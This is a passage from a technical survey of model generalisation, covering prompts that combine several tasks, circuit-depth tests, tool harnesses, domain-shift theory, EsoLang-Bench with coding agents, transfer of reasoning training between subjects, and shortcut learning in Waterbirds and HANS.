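A model may also fail at familiar tasks when several unrelated ones appear in the same prompt. Li and colleagues selected tasks that a model solved in three out of three attempts. They then put several of these in one prompt, asked for all the answers in order, and scored each answer separately. A model that solves a task only 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing the selection, so they measured accuracy on single tasks again in fresh runs.

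Claude Opus 5's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by about 7 percentage points when ten tasks shared a prompt. Several small open models lost much more. Accumulated errors cannot explain the losses, because each task was scored separately and accuracy would have stayed the same if the tasks had no influence on each other. The models also did not run out of space, since nearly all the responses stayed within the context limit. Accuracy fell on most of the other data sets too, but not on two whose questions need little reasoning.

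Li and colleagues attribute the losses to shorter reasoning. By labelling each task in the prompt, they could count the tokens that open models spent on it. If T(k) is the number of reasoning tokens a task receives when k tasks share the prompt, then approximately

T(k)/T(1) = kᵐ.

The median exponent m across models and data sets was −0.54. At that value, a model given ten tasks together would use 10 to the power −0.54, or about 29%, of its usual reasoning tokens on each, and about 2.9 times as many in total as for one task. The exponent ranged from −0.88 to −0.04, so with ten tasks the share of usual tokens used on each would range from 13% to 91%.

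Long and short tasks lost about the same proportion of their tokens, but the long ones lost more accuracy. Suppose one task normally receives 1,000 tokens and needs 200, while another receives 8,000 and needs 5,000. If both are cut to 29% of their usual tokens, the first still has enough with 290, but the second has only 2,320. This would explain why the same tasks tended to fail in prompts of different sizes. The correlation between a model's losses at different sizes was 0.81, compared with 0.24 between different models. Forcibly cutting off the reasoning also harmed long tasks most, which supports the explanation, although forced cuts generally did more damage than having tasks share a prompt.

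The evidence is weaker for Opus 5 because Li and colleagues analysed reasoning length in detail only for open models. With six tasks per prompt, its total output per task fell by 18%. If the same law applied, the exponent would be about −0.11, much closer to zero than the median. The experiment included tasks that Opus 5 did not always solve, yet its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, compared with 25.5 points for the worst small model.

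RL seems to reduce the loss of accuracy without changing how models divide their reasoning between tasks. Li and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3 7B from three stages of training. The number of tokens per task shrank at similar rates in all three, but the version from the final stage, which used RL with automatic checks, lost substantially less accuracy.

This fits the definition of a compositional failure if the whole prompt counts as one task, because the model fails at the whole but reliably performs each part on its own. But none of the ten answers depends on another, so the model never has to apply one skill to the output of another. The failure therefore has little to do with systematicity, and calling it a failure to combine skills would suggest the wrong remedy. Splitting the prompt or allowing more reasoning per task should help, but practice in passing results from one skill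 to another probably would not.

The finding still matters for tests of composition because a model that fails a long chain of steps may have spent too little reasoning on each one. The shorter chains of thought that Shojaee and colleagues saw near the point of collapse may be an example. To separate this cause from difficulty combining steps, one could give a model ten independent steps and ten dependent ones of the same kind and length. If it fails equally often on both, the dependence is probably not the problem.

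### Recovering a Boolean circuit step by step

In long chains, errors at early steps usually affect the later ones. Koplow and colleagues avoided this by supplying the correct results of all earlier steps and testing only the next one. Their task is to work out the structure of a Boolean circuit, a function whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. The circuit has n switches, a₁ to aₙ, and 12 data bits. Its output is

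y = a₁M₁ ⊕ a₂M₂ ⊕ … ⊕ aₙMₙ,

where each term M is 1 if three particular data bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1 and 0 if an even number are. The model receives the first g terms and 32 rows of inputs with their outputs. It has to say which three data bits make up the next term. In these rows, the next switch is always on, all later switches are off, and the earlier ones are on or off at random.

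Suppose the model has learned the first two terms and has to find the third. In one row, both earlier switches are on, and the data bits make M₁ equal to 1 and M₂ equal to 0. If the output is 1, M₃ must be 0, so at least one of its three data bits is 0 in this row. If the output is 0, M₃ must be 1, so all three bits are 1. 32 such rows usually rule out all but one of the 220 possible sets of three bits.

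Koplow and colleagues designed the task to prevent shortcuts. The terms are random, so the known terms alone do not help to predict the next one. The rows alone become less useful as g grows, because more unknown terms affect each output. Since the circuits are random, they are very unlikely to appear in the training data, although the logical operations are familiar. In the sense used earlier, the circuits are new items, but the task needs no new method.

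The table shows how often two frontier models found the next term, with and without the ability to run code. Guessing would succeed once in 220 attempts.

| Known terms (g) | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
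| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Four more requests to Sol with code at the greatest depth ended in server errors. Small Qwen3 models also failed without code, and even the best had fallen nearly to chance at a depth of 31.

This is strong evidence that accuracy falls with depth, even in models from 2026, but weaker evidence of a compositional failure in the strict sense, because the number of evaluations also grows with depth. The model has to find only one term, but it must first work out what the known terms contribute to each output. At a depth of 15, about 7.5 of these terms are active in each row, or about 240 evaluations over 32 rows. At a depth of 127, the total is about 2,000.

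Opus's success rate of 60% at a depth of 15 corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.8% per evaluation, if errors are independent and any error makes the answer wrong. The same accuracy would give a success rate of about 1% at a depth of 127, close to the 3% that Koplow and colleagues observed. Accumulated errors could therefore explain Opus's whole decline, but they explain Sol's less well. An accuracy that gives 3% at a depth of 127 would give about 66% at a depth of 15, and Sol would then have had less than a 2% chance of getting all ten trials right. These estimates are rough, because a model may not need every evaluation and ten trials is a small sample.

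### Whether tools remove the failure

With code, both models solved nearly every circuit problem. This might be because writing a program helps a model find the right method, because the output helps it correct mistakes, or because the computer calculates more reliably than the model does. Koplow and colleagues tested this with two small Qwen3 models. After a model had solved a step at a depth of 31 with code, they left its program and the results in the prompt, gave it the data for the next step, and told it that it could no longer run code. Accuracy was at most 0.4%, about the level of guessing, and three chances to revise the answer did not raise it.

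Running the program was therefore essential. A program for this task does not have to get longer as the circuit grows, because it can repeat the same few instructions for every known term. The model has to combine only a small, roughly constant number of ideas to write it, and the computer then performs thousands of evaluations without error. Similarly, in Lawsen's test with 15 disks, a short program generated more than 32,000 moves.

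Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to test what a model understands. They compare the model with a student in a mathematics exam, whose teacher already knows the answers. However, people use pen and paper or a computer for long calculations, and this does not mean that they cannot reason. A model that writes a correct general program has also shown some understanding of the task, perhaps more than a model that lists thousands of moves.

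Tools therefore work around this failure more than they fix it. The model and computer together are reliable, but the model alone still fails when it has to carry out the steps itself. This may not matter to someone who uses the whole system, but it is important for predicting the model's behaviour, because the failure should return wherever the model cannot delegate the steps, for example when no program can perform them.

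Some of these tasks can still be divided among several calls to a language model. No simple program can decide what thousands of short texts are about, but a language model can label a few at a time. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) compares several harnesses on long tasks. In one of them, the Recursive Language Model, the main model writes code that divides the long input into pieces, passes these to other language model calls, and combines the answers, instead of reading the input directly.

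Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with RL on short tasks, with and without harnesses, and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model often did better on the training tasks but improved less on the long ones. With the recursive harness, its results on long tasks closely followed its results on short ones. The researchers attribute this to each call receiving a short input of a familiar kind, even if the whole task is new. Where they could check the individual answers, accuracy was similarly high in short and long tasks. This agrees with the bound of He and colleagues, which allows a higher failure rate when a task contains situations that are rare in the training data, because the harness keeps the steps familiar as the task grows.

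The model still has to divide the task correctly. Zhang and colleagues also tested Pi, a harness for coding agents that can pass work to other agents. On short tasks, models using Pi learned strategies, such as reading fixed parts of the data, that did not work on longer inputs. Another harness, CodeAct, let the model run code but not call other models. It did well when a program could solve the task but poorly when the task required many separate judgements about the text.

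Tool use can also be compositional. He et al. trained a model with RL on requests that required one function call, such as to a weather service, and tested it on requests that required several. The training did not generalise well to these requests, whereas training on requests with several calls worked for both kinds. This pilot study used only one small model, but it suggests that a model may need practice in combining tools before it can rely on tools to combine other skills.

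## Domain shift

Even a model that combines its skills reliably may fail on inputs from an unfamiliar domain. In learning theory, a domain is a distribution of inputs together with the rule that determines their correct answers. The source domain supplies the training data, and the target domain is where people use the model. In practice, researchers treat data with a shared property, such as coming from the same website or hospital, as one domain.

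### Topic, style, language, time and format

A classifier trained on English film reviews can meet at least five kinds of domain shift.

| Shift | Example | What often changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Reviews of kitchen appliances | Vocabulary, and which remarks count as praise |
| Style | Film reviews full of slang | The age and background of the writers |
| Language | Film reviews in Finnish | Idioms, and the films people discuss |
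| Time | Film reviews from ten years later | Topic and style, and sometimes the correct answers |
| Format | Transcripts of spoken film reviews | Length, punctuation and the order of points |

All five are covariate shifts as long as each review keeps its correct label. Researchers can isolate some of them, for example by carefully translating a review to change its language but keep its topic, or carefully paraphrasing it to change its style but keep its opinion. Time is harder to isolate, because later reviews discuss different films in newer slang. A drop in accuracy between two natural data sets therefore often has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

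### A bound on the target error

Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, give a bound on the error in the target domain. For a classifier f that answers yes or no, with source domain P and target domain Q,

R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ,

where R is the error rate. The first term on the right is the source error, which a held-out test estimates.

The second term measures how much the two domains differ, using only models that the network could represent. Two such models may give different answers more often in one domain than in the other. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between the source and target rates of differing answers over all pairs of these models, so ½d lies between 0 and 1.

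The last term, λ, is the best joint error, meaning the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can achieve. It is large if the two domains require conflicting answers.

To prove the bound, let g be the model with the lowest joint error, λ = R(g, P) + R(g, Q). If f is wrong on a target input, then either g is also wrong or the two models disagree. The target error of f is therefore at most R(g, Q) plus the rate at which f and g disagree in the target domain. By the definition of d, this rate is at most ½d higher than in the source domain. In the source domain, f and g can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most R(f, P) + R(g, P). Adding these terms gives the bound.

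The classifier in the earlier worked example misclassified 2% of plain reviews and 30% of sarcastic ones, and 5% of the source reviews were sarcastic. Suppose the best model in the class misclassifies 1% of each type, so λ is 2%, and the domains differ only in their share of sarcastic reviews. The difference between domains in how often two models disagree is then largest when the models disagree on exactly the sarcastic reviews, so ½d is the change in the share of sarcastic reviews.

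| Sarcastic reviews in target | Source error | ½d | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4% | 5% | 2% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| 60% | 3.4% | 55% | 2% | 60.4% | 18.8% |

The bound is a useful guarantee when 10% of the reviews are sarcastic. At 60%, it allows an error rate worse than random guessing, even though the classifier is right more than 80% of the time. If the target reviews are in Finnish, two models can agree on every English review and disagree on every Finnish one. Then ½d is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%, however accurate the classifier is on Finnish reviews.

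Large networks can distinguish almost any two sources, so ½d is often close to 1 for them. A richer class of models can lower λ but can only raise d. The basic difficulty is that d depends on the worst pair of models in the class, which may behave quite differently from the trained model.

A developer can estimate d from unlabelled inputs alone. If a classifier trained to tell the two domains apart misclassifies a fraction e of an even mixture of their inputs, ½d is roughly 1 − 2e. λ is harder to check because it depends on the correct labels in the target domain, which the developer usually lacks.

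### Accuracy on the line

Experimental results are more encouraging than the bound. In 2019, researchers built ImageNetV2, a new test set for the image collection ImageNet, by following the original collection procedure as closely as possible. Models still scored markedly lower on it than on the original test set. WILDS, a collection of data sets released soon afterwards, covers shifts that occur in practice, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue samples from a new hospital and product reviews by new customers.

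Accuracy fell on such tests, but often predictably. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on variants of ImageNet, satellite and wildlife images from WILDS, and other data. On a plot of accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on familiar data, the models lie close to a line, usually after a standard rescaling of the axes. The pattern held across architectures, training-set sizes and lengths of training, and it was more precise than existing theory of domain shift would suggest.

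Effective robustness is a model's distance above this line. Suppose that models with 70% accuracy on familiar images typically score 55% on shifted ones, and that models with 80% typically score 67%. A new model that scores 80% and 72% has an effective robustness of 5 percentage points. Another that scores 90% and 79% does better on the shifted images, but its effective robustness is zero because it lies on the line. Its higher accuracy on familiar images accounts for its higher accuracy on shifted ones.

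*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where networks' accuracy on the target data is linearly related to their accuracy on the source data, the rate at which two networks agree with each other follows a similar line. Measuring agreement requires no correct answers, so a developer can estimate accuracy on the target data without labelling it.

The regularity has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificially corrupted images and for the tissue samples. Similarly, the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained scored almost equally on standard images but differed on pixelated ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the correlation can even become negative when the training data is noisy. To fit mislabelled examples, a model has to use features that are irrelevant to the task. This may reduce its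 accuracy only slightly on familiar data but cause many errors when those features change.

### EsoLang-Bench

Programming languages are a convenient test of domain shift for language models, because a model can be asked to solve the same problem in a common language or a rare one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) tested five models on 80 problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The models had to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five "esoteric" languages, which were designed to be strange. In Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and a Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play.

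A solution counted as correct only if it passed all six tests. The top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. Their best result in any esoteric language was GPT-5.4's 11.2%, or nine problems, in Befunge-98, which arranges instructions on a two-dimensional grid. No model solved an esoteric-language problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels, and none solved any problem in Whitespace.

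The prompt fully documented the language, so the models did not have to rely on memory for its rules. Sharma and Chopra report that adding three solved examples raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, but averaging their published scores over all models and languages gives a gain of only about 0.25 points. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from no effect. Some methods also gave the model error messages and up to five attempts, which produced the 11.2% but helped little elsewhere.

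The researchers attribute the failures mainly to scarce training data. On GitHub, they counted 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and only 11 as Shakespeare. But the rarer languages in this test are also harder to program in. Brainfuck has eight commands, which do little more than move a pointer along a row of memory cells, change the current cell by one, and repeat. Even an expert needs far longer to write a program in Brainfuck than in Python.

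The project counts also predict the results poorly. Models did better in Befunge-98, with 86 projects, than in Brainfuck, with 2,028, or Whitespace, with 125. Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation, since leading models solve olympiad mathematics. But olympiad mathematics is difficult in a different way, and they concede that a causal test would need an invented language of controlled complexity, with models given different amounts of exposure to it in training.

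### Coding agents on the same problems

Three months later, one of the same models solved nearly all of these problems. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, on four of the five languages. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. An agent worked through all 80 problems in one session. It could test its programs any number of times and submit up to three solutions per problem to the hidden tests.

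The table compares the two models that appear in both studies. The EsoLang-Bench columns give each model's best result across the five prompting methods.

| Language | GPT-5.4, EsoLang-Bench | GPT-5.4, agent | Kimi K2.5, EsoLang-Bench | Kimi K2.5, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
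| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code rather than write these difficult languages directly. They used this technique, known as metaprogramming, without being told to.

The technique helps because Brainfuck programmers have to keep track of cell positions themselves. To add the number in the current cell to the one three cells to the right, a programmer can write `[->>>+<<<]`, which repeatedly subtracts one from the current cell, moves three cells right, adds one there and moves back. If the second number later moves to another cell, the programmer has to change every such row of arrows. A Python function can instead take the names of two cells and calculate the number of arrows, so the agent corrects the layout once and generates the program again. On one easy problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote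 a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed all the tests.

When Sharma and colleagues then forbade metaprogramming, GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's from 64 to 27. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked about as well as Python for GPT-5.4 and somewhat less well for Opus in Rust, so the main requirement seems to be a familiar language. Even without metaprogramming, GPT-5.4 solved far more problems than the five it solved in EsoLang-Bench, so unlimited testing and a lasting workspace probably account for part of the improvement, and metaprogramming for most of the rest.

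The weaker agents had the same tools but mostly did not manage this. Written advice to use a generator barely helped them. When the researchers supplied working Python helper functions, without solutions to any of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini apparently lacked the ability to build and debug the necessary code more than they lacked the idea of using a generator.

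EsoLang-Bench shows that models which solve a problem in Python often cannot write the solution directly in an unfamiliar language, even with its documentation, but it does not show that they cannot solve the problem in that language by any means. The agents reached high scores in Brainfuck largely by writing generators for the code, which moved most of the work into a familiar domain. This still took some generalisation, because the agents had to understand Brainfuck's rules well enough for the generators to produce correct code. The models' training data are undisclosed, and Sharma and colleagues make no formal claim that the languages are out-of-distribution.

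The agents' scores also fit accuracy on the line poorly. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 scored 78.2% and 76.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairs to real Python projects, but averaged 99.7% and 11.3% on the esoteric languages. The sample is only six agents, but it shows that agents with nearly equal scores in a familiar domain can perform very differently in an unfamiliar one.

### Reasoning training in one subject and results in another

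Reasoning models receive much of their training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, but people use them for many other subjects. Whether the training transfers may depend on the training method. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task with street images, then changed the rules of the tasks or the appearance of the images. RL improved performance on the changed versions, while SFT seemed to make the models memorise the training rules.

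The title of Chu and colleagues' paper overstates their result, because they applied RL to models that had already had SFT. They found this first stage necessary to make the output format stable enough for RL to work. The choice of SFT data may matter as much as the method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the data to narrow the gap between SFT and RL, and points out that small models can reason better after SFT on a stronger model's answers than after RL.

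Transfer also depends on the subjects involved. In *When Domains Interact* (February 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues used RL to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects. The table gives the change in accuracy on each subject, in percentage points.

| Training subject | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
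| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics scores rose by at least 18 points whatever the training subject, but logic and puzzle scores rose greatly only when the model trained on the same kind of problem. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, which any reasoning training could bring out, but had much less experience with these logic problems and puzzles.

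Some of the apparent transfer may come from the model learning to finish and format its answers. The science test, GPQA, offers four answers per question, so guessing gives 25%. The model started at about 10%, so it must often have failed to give an answer in the required form. Training on mathematics raised its score only to 19.6%, still below chance, so learning to finish and format answers could explain the whole gain. It may also explain some of the gains in mathematics.

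The order of training also mattered. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Training on mathematics before science raised the score to 40.8%, but training on mathematics after science lowered it to 25.4%. A model can thus lose much of what it learned in one domain while improving in another.

Whether training in one field helps or hurts performance in another can depend on the starting model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved on most mathematics tests, but on 8 of the 14 tests in other fields, one model's score rose and the other's fell. The table shows some of the changes in percentage points, along with the results of SFT on 40,000 worked solutions.

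| Test | Qwen, RL | Gemma, RL | Qwen, SFT | Gemma, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | +11.9 | +2.0 | +12.2 | −0.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +4.9 | −2.2 | +13.7 | −5.3 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 | +7.5 | −19.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 | +16.7 | −9.1 |
| ToolUse (use of tools) | −8.2 | +9.3 | −26.8 | −34.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −6.6 | −1.2 | −44.2 | −45.4 |

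Overall, SFT did more damage than RL outside mathematics, in line with the earlier claim. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests after SFT, but Qwen gained more on GPQA-Diamond from SFT than from RL. The worked solutions came from a larger Qwen model, so they may have suited Qwen better than Gemma. Some of the losses may again be due to the format of the answers. After SFT, both models scored exactly 0% on two tests, which is more likely if the scoring procedure rejected their answers than if they had lost all their knowledge.

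Cheng and colleagues explain the effects of RL by dividing a solution into choosing a strategy and executing it. In their simplified model, RL keeps the strategies that the training problems reward most, eliminates the others, and preserves the starting model's preferences among those that remain. They use an invented example to show how the same training can therefore help one model and harm another on a new task.

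| Strategy | Rewarded in training | Works on the new task | Model 1 uses it | Model 2 uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | 20% | 40% |
| B | Yes | Yes | 40% | 20% |
| C | No | Yes | 10% | 30% |
| D | No | No | 30% | 10% |

Before training, both models choose a working strategy half the time. After training, only A and B remain. Model 1 then chooses a working strategy in about 67% of attempts (0.4/(0.2 + 0.4)), and Model 2 in about 33% (0.2/(0.4 + 0.2)).

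The evidence for this explanation comes from Qwen alone. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in Qwen's answers fell from 3.24 per question to 2.66 after RL. However, 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy absent from all 16 of the original model's answers to the same question, so training also made some rare strategies common or introduced new ones. The researchers did not examine Gemma's strategies, so they have not shown that this mechanism caused the opposite results. Another difference is that Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, while Qwen had only been pretrained, so Qwen had more to gain from learning how to answer questions at all.

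### Medical and molecular images

A failure in a new domain can also have several causes within the model. In *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes for 15 models that process both images and text, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3. On photographs and drawings of common objects, the best models matched or beat earlier specialised systems. On medical scans and pictures of molecules, most results were close to chance. Gemini, for example, averaged 45.6% on nine such data sets, where guessing gives 38.3% and specialised systems average 79.9%.

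The clearest exception was HAM10000, a collection of photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, on which Gemini scored 57.1%, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. Even this score may not reflect much medical skill, because most of the photographs show harmless moles and a model can score well by giving the most common diagnosis.

Zhang and colleagues tested three possible causes:

- **Misunderstanding the question.** The researchers added explanations of the field and of each category to the prompt. This raised Gemini's average score by only 1.4 points and lowered GPT-4's by 22.8. Yet two models that answered questions about the prompts, Gemini and Qwen2-VL, scored at least 9 out of 10 for understanding.
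- **Missing visual information.** The researchers took the internal features that CLIP, an image model, computes from a picture and trained a simple linear classifier on them. It reached 84% on HAM10000, whereas CLIP without this training scored 21.9%. The features of other open models worked about as well, so the necessary information was present.
- **A missing link between features and categories.** A model may detect a pattern in a scan without having learned which diagnosis it indicates. To supply this link, the researchers put labelled examples in the prompt. With eight examples, GPT-4's accuracy on one set of chest X-rays rose from 45.3% to 84.3%, and Gemini's accuracy on a set of CT scans rose from 54.3% to 81.3%.

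The researchers conclude that the missing link is the main cause. Their argument is convincing for several medical data sets but weaker for molecules, where examples in the prompt brought no consistent gain. The linear classifier reached 76–77% on two molecular data sets, so useful features were available, but it learned from far more than eight examples. They also could not inspect the internal features of GPT-4 or Gemini. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the same three tests would work on a newer model.

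### Four remedies

Broader pretraining turns some unfamiliar domains into familiar ones. This probably explains the high scores on common objects, since the web contains many photographs and drawings of them. Broader pretraining helps less with domains that remain rare. A larger model is not a reliable substitute for more varied data. When Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP models of different sizes on five data sets with domain shifts, the larger models did not consistently do better, and accuracy fell noticeably on two of the sets.

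Training on data from the target domain is more direct, and it produced the largest gain in the experiments on reasoning, where the model's logic score rose by 76.6 points. If only a little target data is available, a developer can minimise a weighted sum of the errors in both domains,

α × (target error) + (1 − α) × (source error).

Ben-David and colleagues show how the best weight α depends on the divergence, the amount of data from each domain and the complexity of the model class. Roughly, the target data should get more weight when they are plentiful or when the source is very different. With the best α, the error bound is at least as tight as their bounds for using only target data or weighting both errors equally. But adaptation requires correct answers from the target domain, and it can reduce performance elsewhere, as happened in science after training on mathematics.

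Examples in the prompt avoid this damage because they leave the model's parameters unchanged. They seem to work when the model already has most of the skill and needs only a link to the new domain, which labelled X-rays can provide. Sharma and Chopra cite a similar result for Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. The examples barely helped with Brainfuck or Whitespace, which have no close relative of this kind.

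Zhang and colleagues found that examples from a related domain helped almost as much as examples from the target domain. The mix of answers among the examples matters more. Gemini scored 82.8% on the chest X-rays with four examples of each of two categories, but 70–73% with seven of one and one of the other. Someone who does not know how common each diagnosis is among new patients may therefore choose examples that make the model worse.

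Tools can let a model avoid an unfamiliar domain without new training data, as the Python generators did. This requires an exact way to translate from a familiar domain into the new one and a way to test the result. Brainfuck meets both requirements because its rules are fully specified and an interpreter immediately reveals many mistakes. But no program can convert a chest X-ray into a familiar kind of picture while preserving every sign of disease, and the correct diagnosis may take weeks to confirm.

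## Reliance on spurious features

A model can also fail in a new setting because it learned the wrong rule. An image classifier may learn to recognise water instead of ducks if nearly all the ducks in its training photographs are on water. This rule is called a shortcut, and the water is a spurious feature. The shortcut also works on held-out photographs from the same source, so an ordinary test does not reveal it.

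### When a feature is spurious

Ducks spend much of their time on water, so a water background is relevant to whether a bird is a duck. The background is still a spurious feature, because its link with the answer changes with the circumstances, while the bird's shape has much the same link with the answer everywhere. Let Y be the correct answer, Z a feature of the input, and e a setting in which people will use the model, such as a particular place. Z is spurious if it predicts Y in the training data but P(Y given Z) is different in some setting e.

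Suppose the training photographs come from a lake where 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have water behind them. In one blurred photograph, the bird's shape alone gives a 60% probability that it is a waterbird, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If shape and background are unrelated among birds of the same type, water in the background multiplies these odds by 95/5 = 19, to 28.5 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. This is the right estimate for photographs from the lake, where the background is useful evidence. In a zoo where both kinds of bird are equally often in front of water, the probability should stay at 60%, but a model trained on the lake photographs would still give 97%.

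So whether a feature is spurious depends on where people will use the model. The background is good evidence if they use it only at the lake, but spurious if they also use it at the zoo. If the bird is clearly visible, the correct answer for the whole photograph is the same in both places, so the change from lake to zoo is a covariate shift, even though it changes the link between the background and the answer.

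### Why training favours a shortcut

Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the training photographs, with water behind waterbirds and land behind landbirds. The model can tell the kind of bird from its shape in only 90% of them, because some are blurred. The table shows how accurately each feature alone identifies the kind of bird as the background becomes less reliable.

| Photographs in which the background matches the bird | Accuracy using the background | Accuracy using the shape |
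|---|---|---|
| 95% (training) | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% |

If errors in the two features are independent, a model that uses both is no more accurate on the training photographs than one that uses only the background. Of 1,000 photographs, both features are right in 855, only the background in 95, only the shape in 45, and neither in 5. When the features disagree, the background is right in 95 of 140 cases, or 68%. The most accurate rule therefore always follows the background and gives the same answers as a model that ignores the bird.

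This is a structural failure in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues, so retraining with a new random seed will not remove it. More photographs from the same source will not remove it either, because they only strengthen the evidence that the background is the better guide at the lake. With 10,000 photographs, the background still gives the right label in 950 of 1,400 disagreements (68%).

If, however, the model can recognise every bird by its shape, the shape rule makes no training errors, while the shortcut misclassifies every mismatched photograph. Training may still favour the shortcut, because neural networks tend to learn simple features before complicated ones and may never learn the complicated ones properly. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, which is one kind of inductive bias.

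A model with two parameters shows how this can happen. Let y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The model computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive. Both features predict the answer perfectly in training, but the background gives a stronger signal: x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y. Training starts with both parameters at zero and changes each one in proportion to its input, so w₁ is always three times w₂. The score is then

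3w₁y + w₂y = 9w₂y + w₂y,

and the background contributes nine-tenths of it. If the link between background and bird reverses, the score becomes −9w₂y + w₂y = −8w₂y, which is wrong for every bird, although the other feature is still perfect. More training examples of the same kind increase both parameters but leave their ratio unchanged.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues demonstrated a more extreme version in deep networks. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, always pairing a 0 with one kind of vehicle and a 1 with another, so that either half was enough to classify the image. When they shuffled the digits between test images, accuracy fell to about chance, and when they shuffled the vehicles, it hardly changed. The networks had learned almost nothing from the vehicles, although they could have learned to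 classify them quite well.

### Waterbirds and HANS

The bird example comes from Waterbirds, a standard test data set that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made by placing pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds, as described in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It contains all four combinations of bird and background, but the mismatched ones are rare in training (*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation*, 2023).

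| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. After ordinary training, the network that Sagawa and colleagues tested had an average accuracy of 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but a worst-group accuracy of only 60.0%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so an error rate of 40% in that group lowers the average by only about half a percentage point. A network that used only the background would have scored 0% on the mismatched groups, so this one must also have used the birds.

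In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found a comparable shortcut in models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, the usual training set for this task, the second sentence usually follows from the first if it contains only words from the first. They counted 2,158 training examples that fit this rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right in about 89% of these cases.

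They built a test called HANS, in which this rule and two related ones give the right answer for half the pairs. The pairs about the doctor and the lawyer, on which 100 copies of BERT later had such different results, come from HANS. The four models in the original study, including BERT, were nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first. When it did not, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. Scores far below chance are good evidence of a shortcut, because a model that merely found the sentences difficult should do about as well as guessing.

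The 100 copies of BERT complicate this explanation, because they had the same training data but evidently differed in how much they used the shortcut. Some copies may have learned a better rule from the 261 counterexamples.

### Grammar as a shortcut

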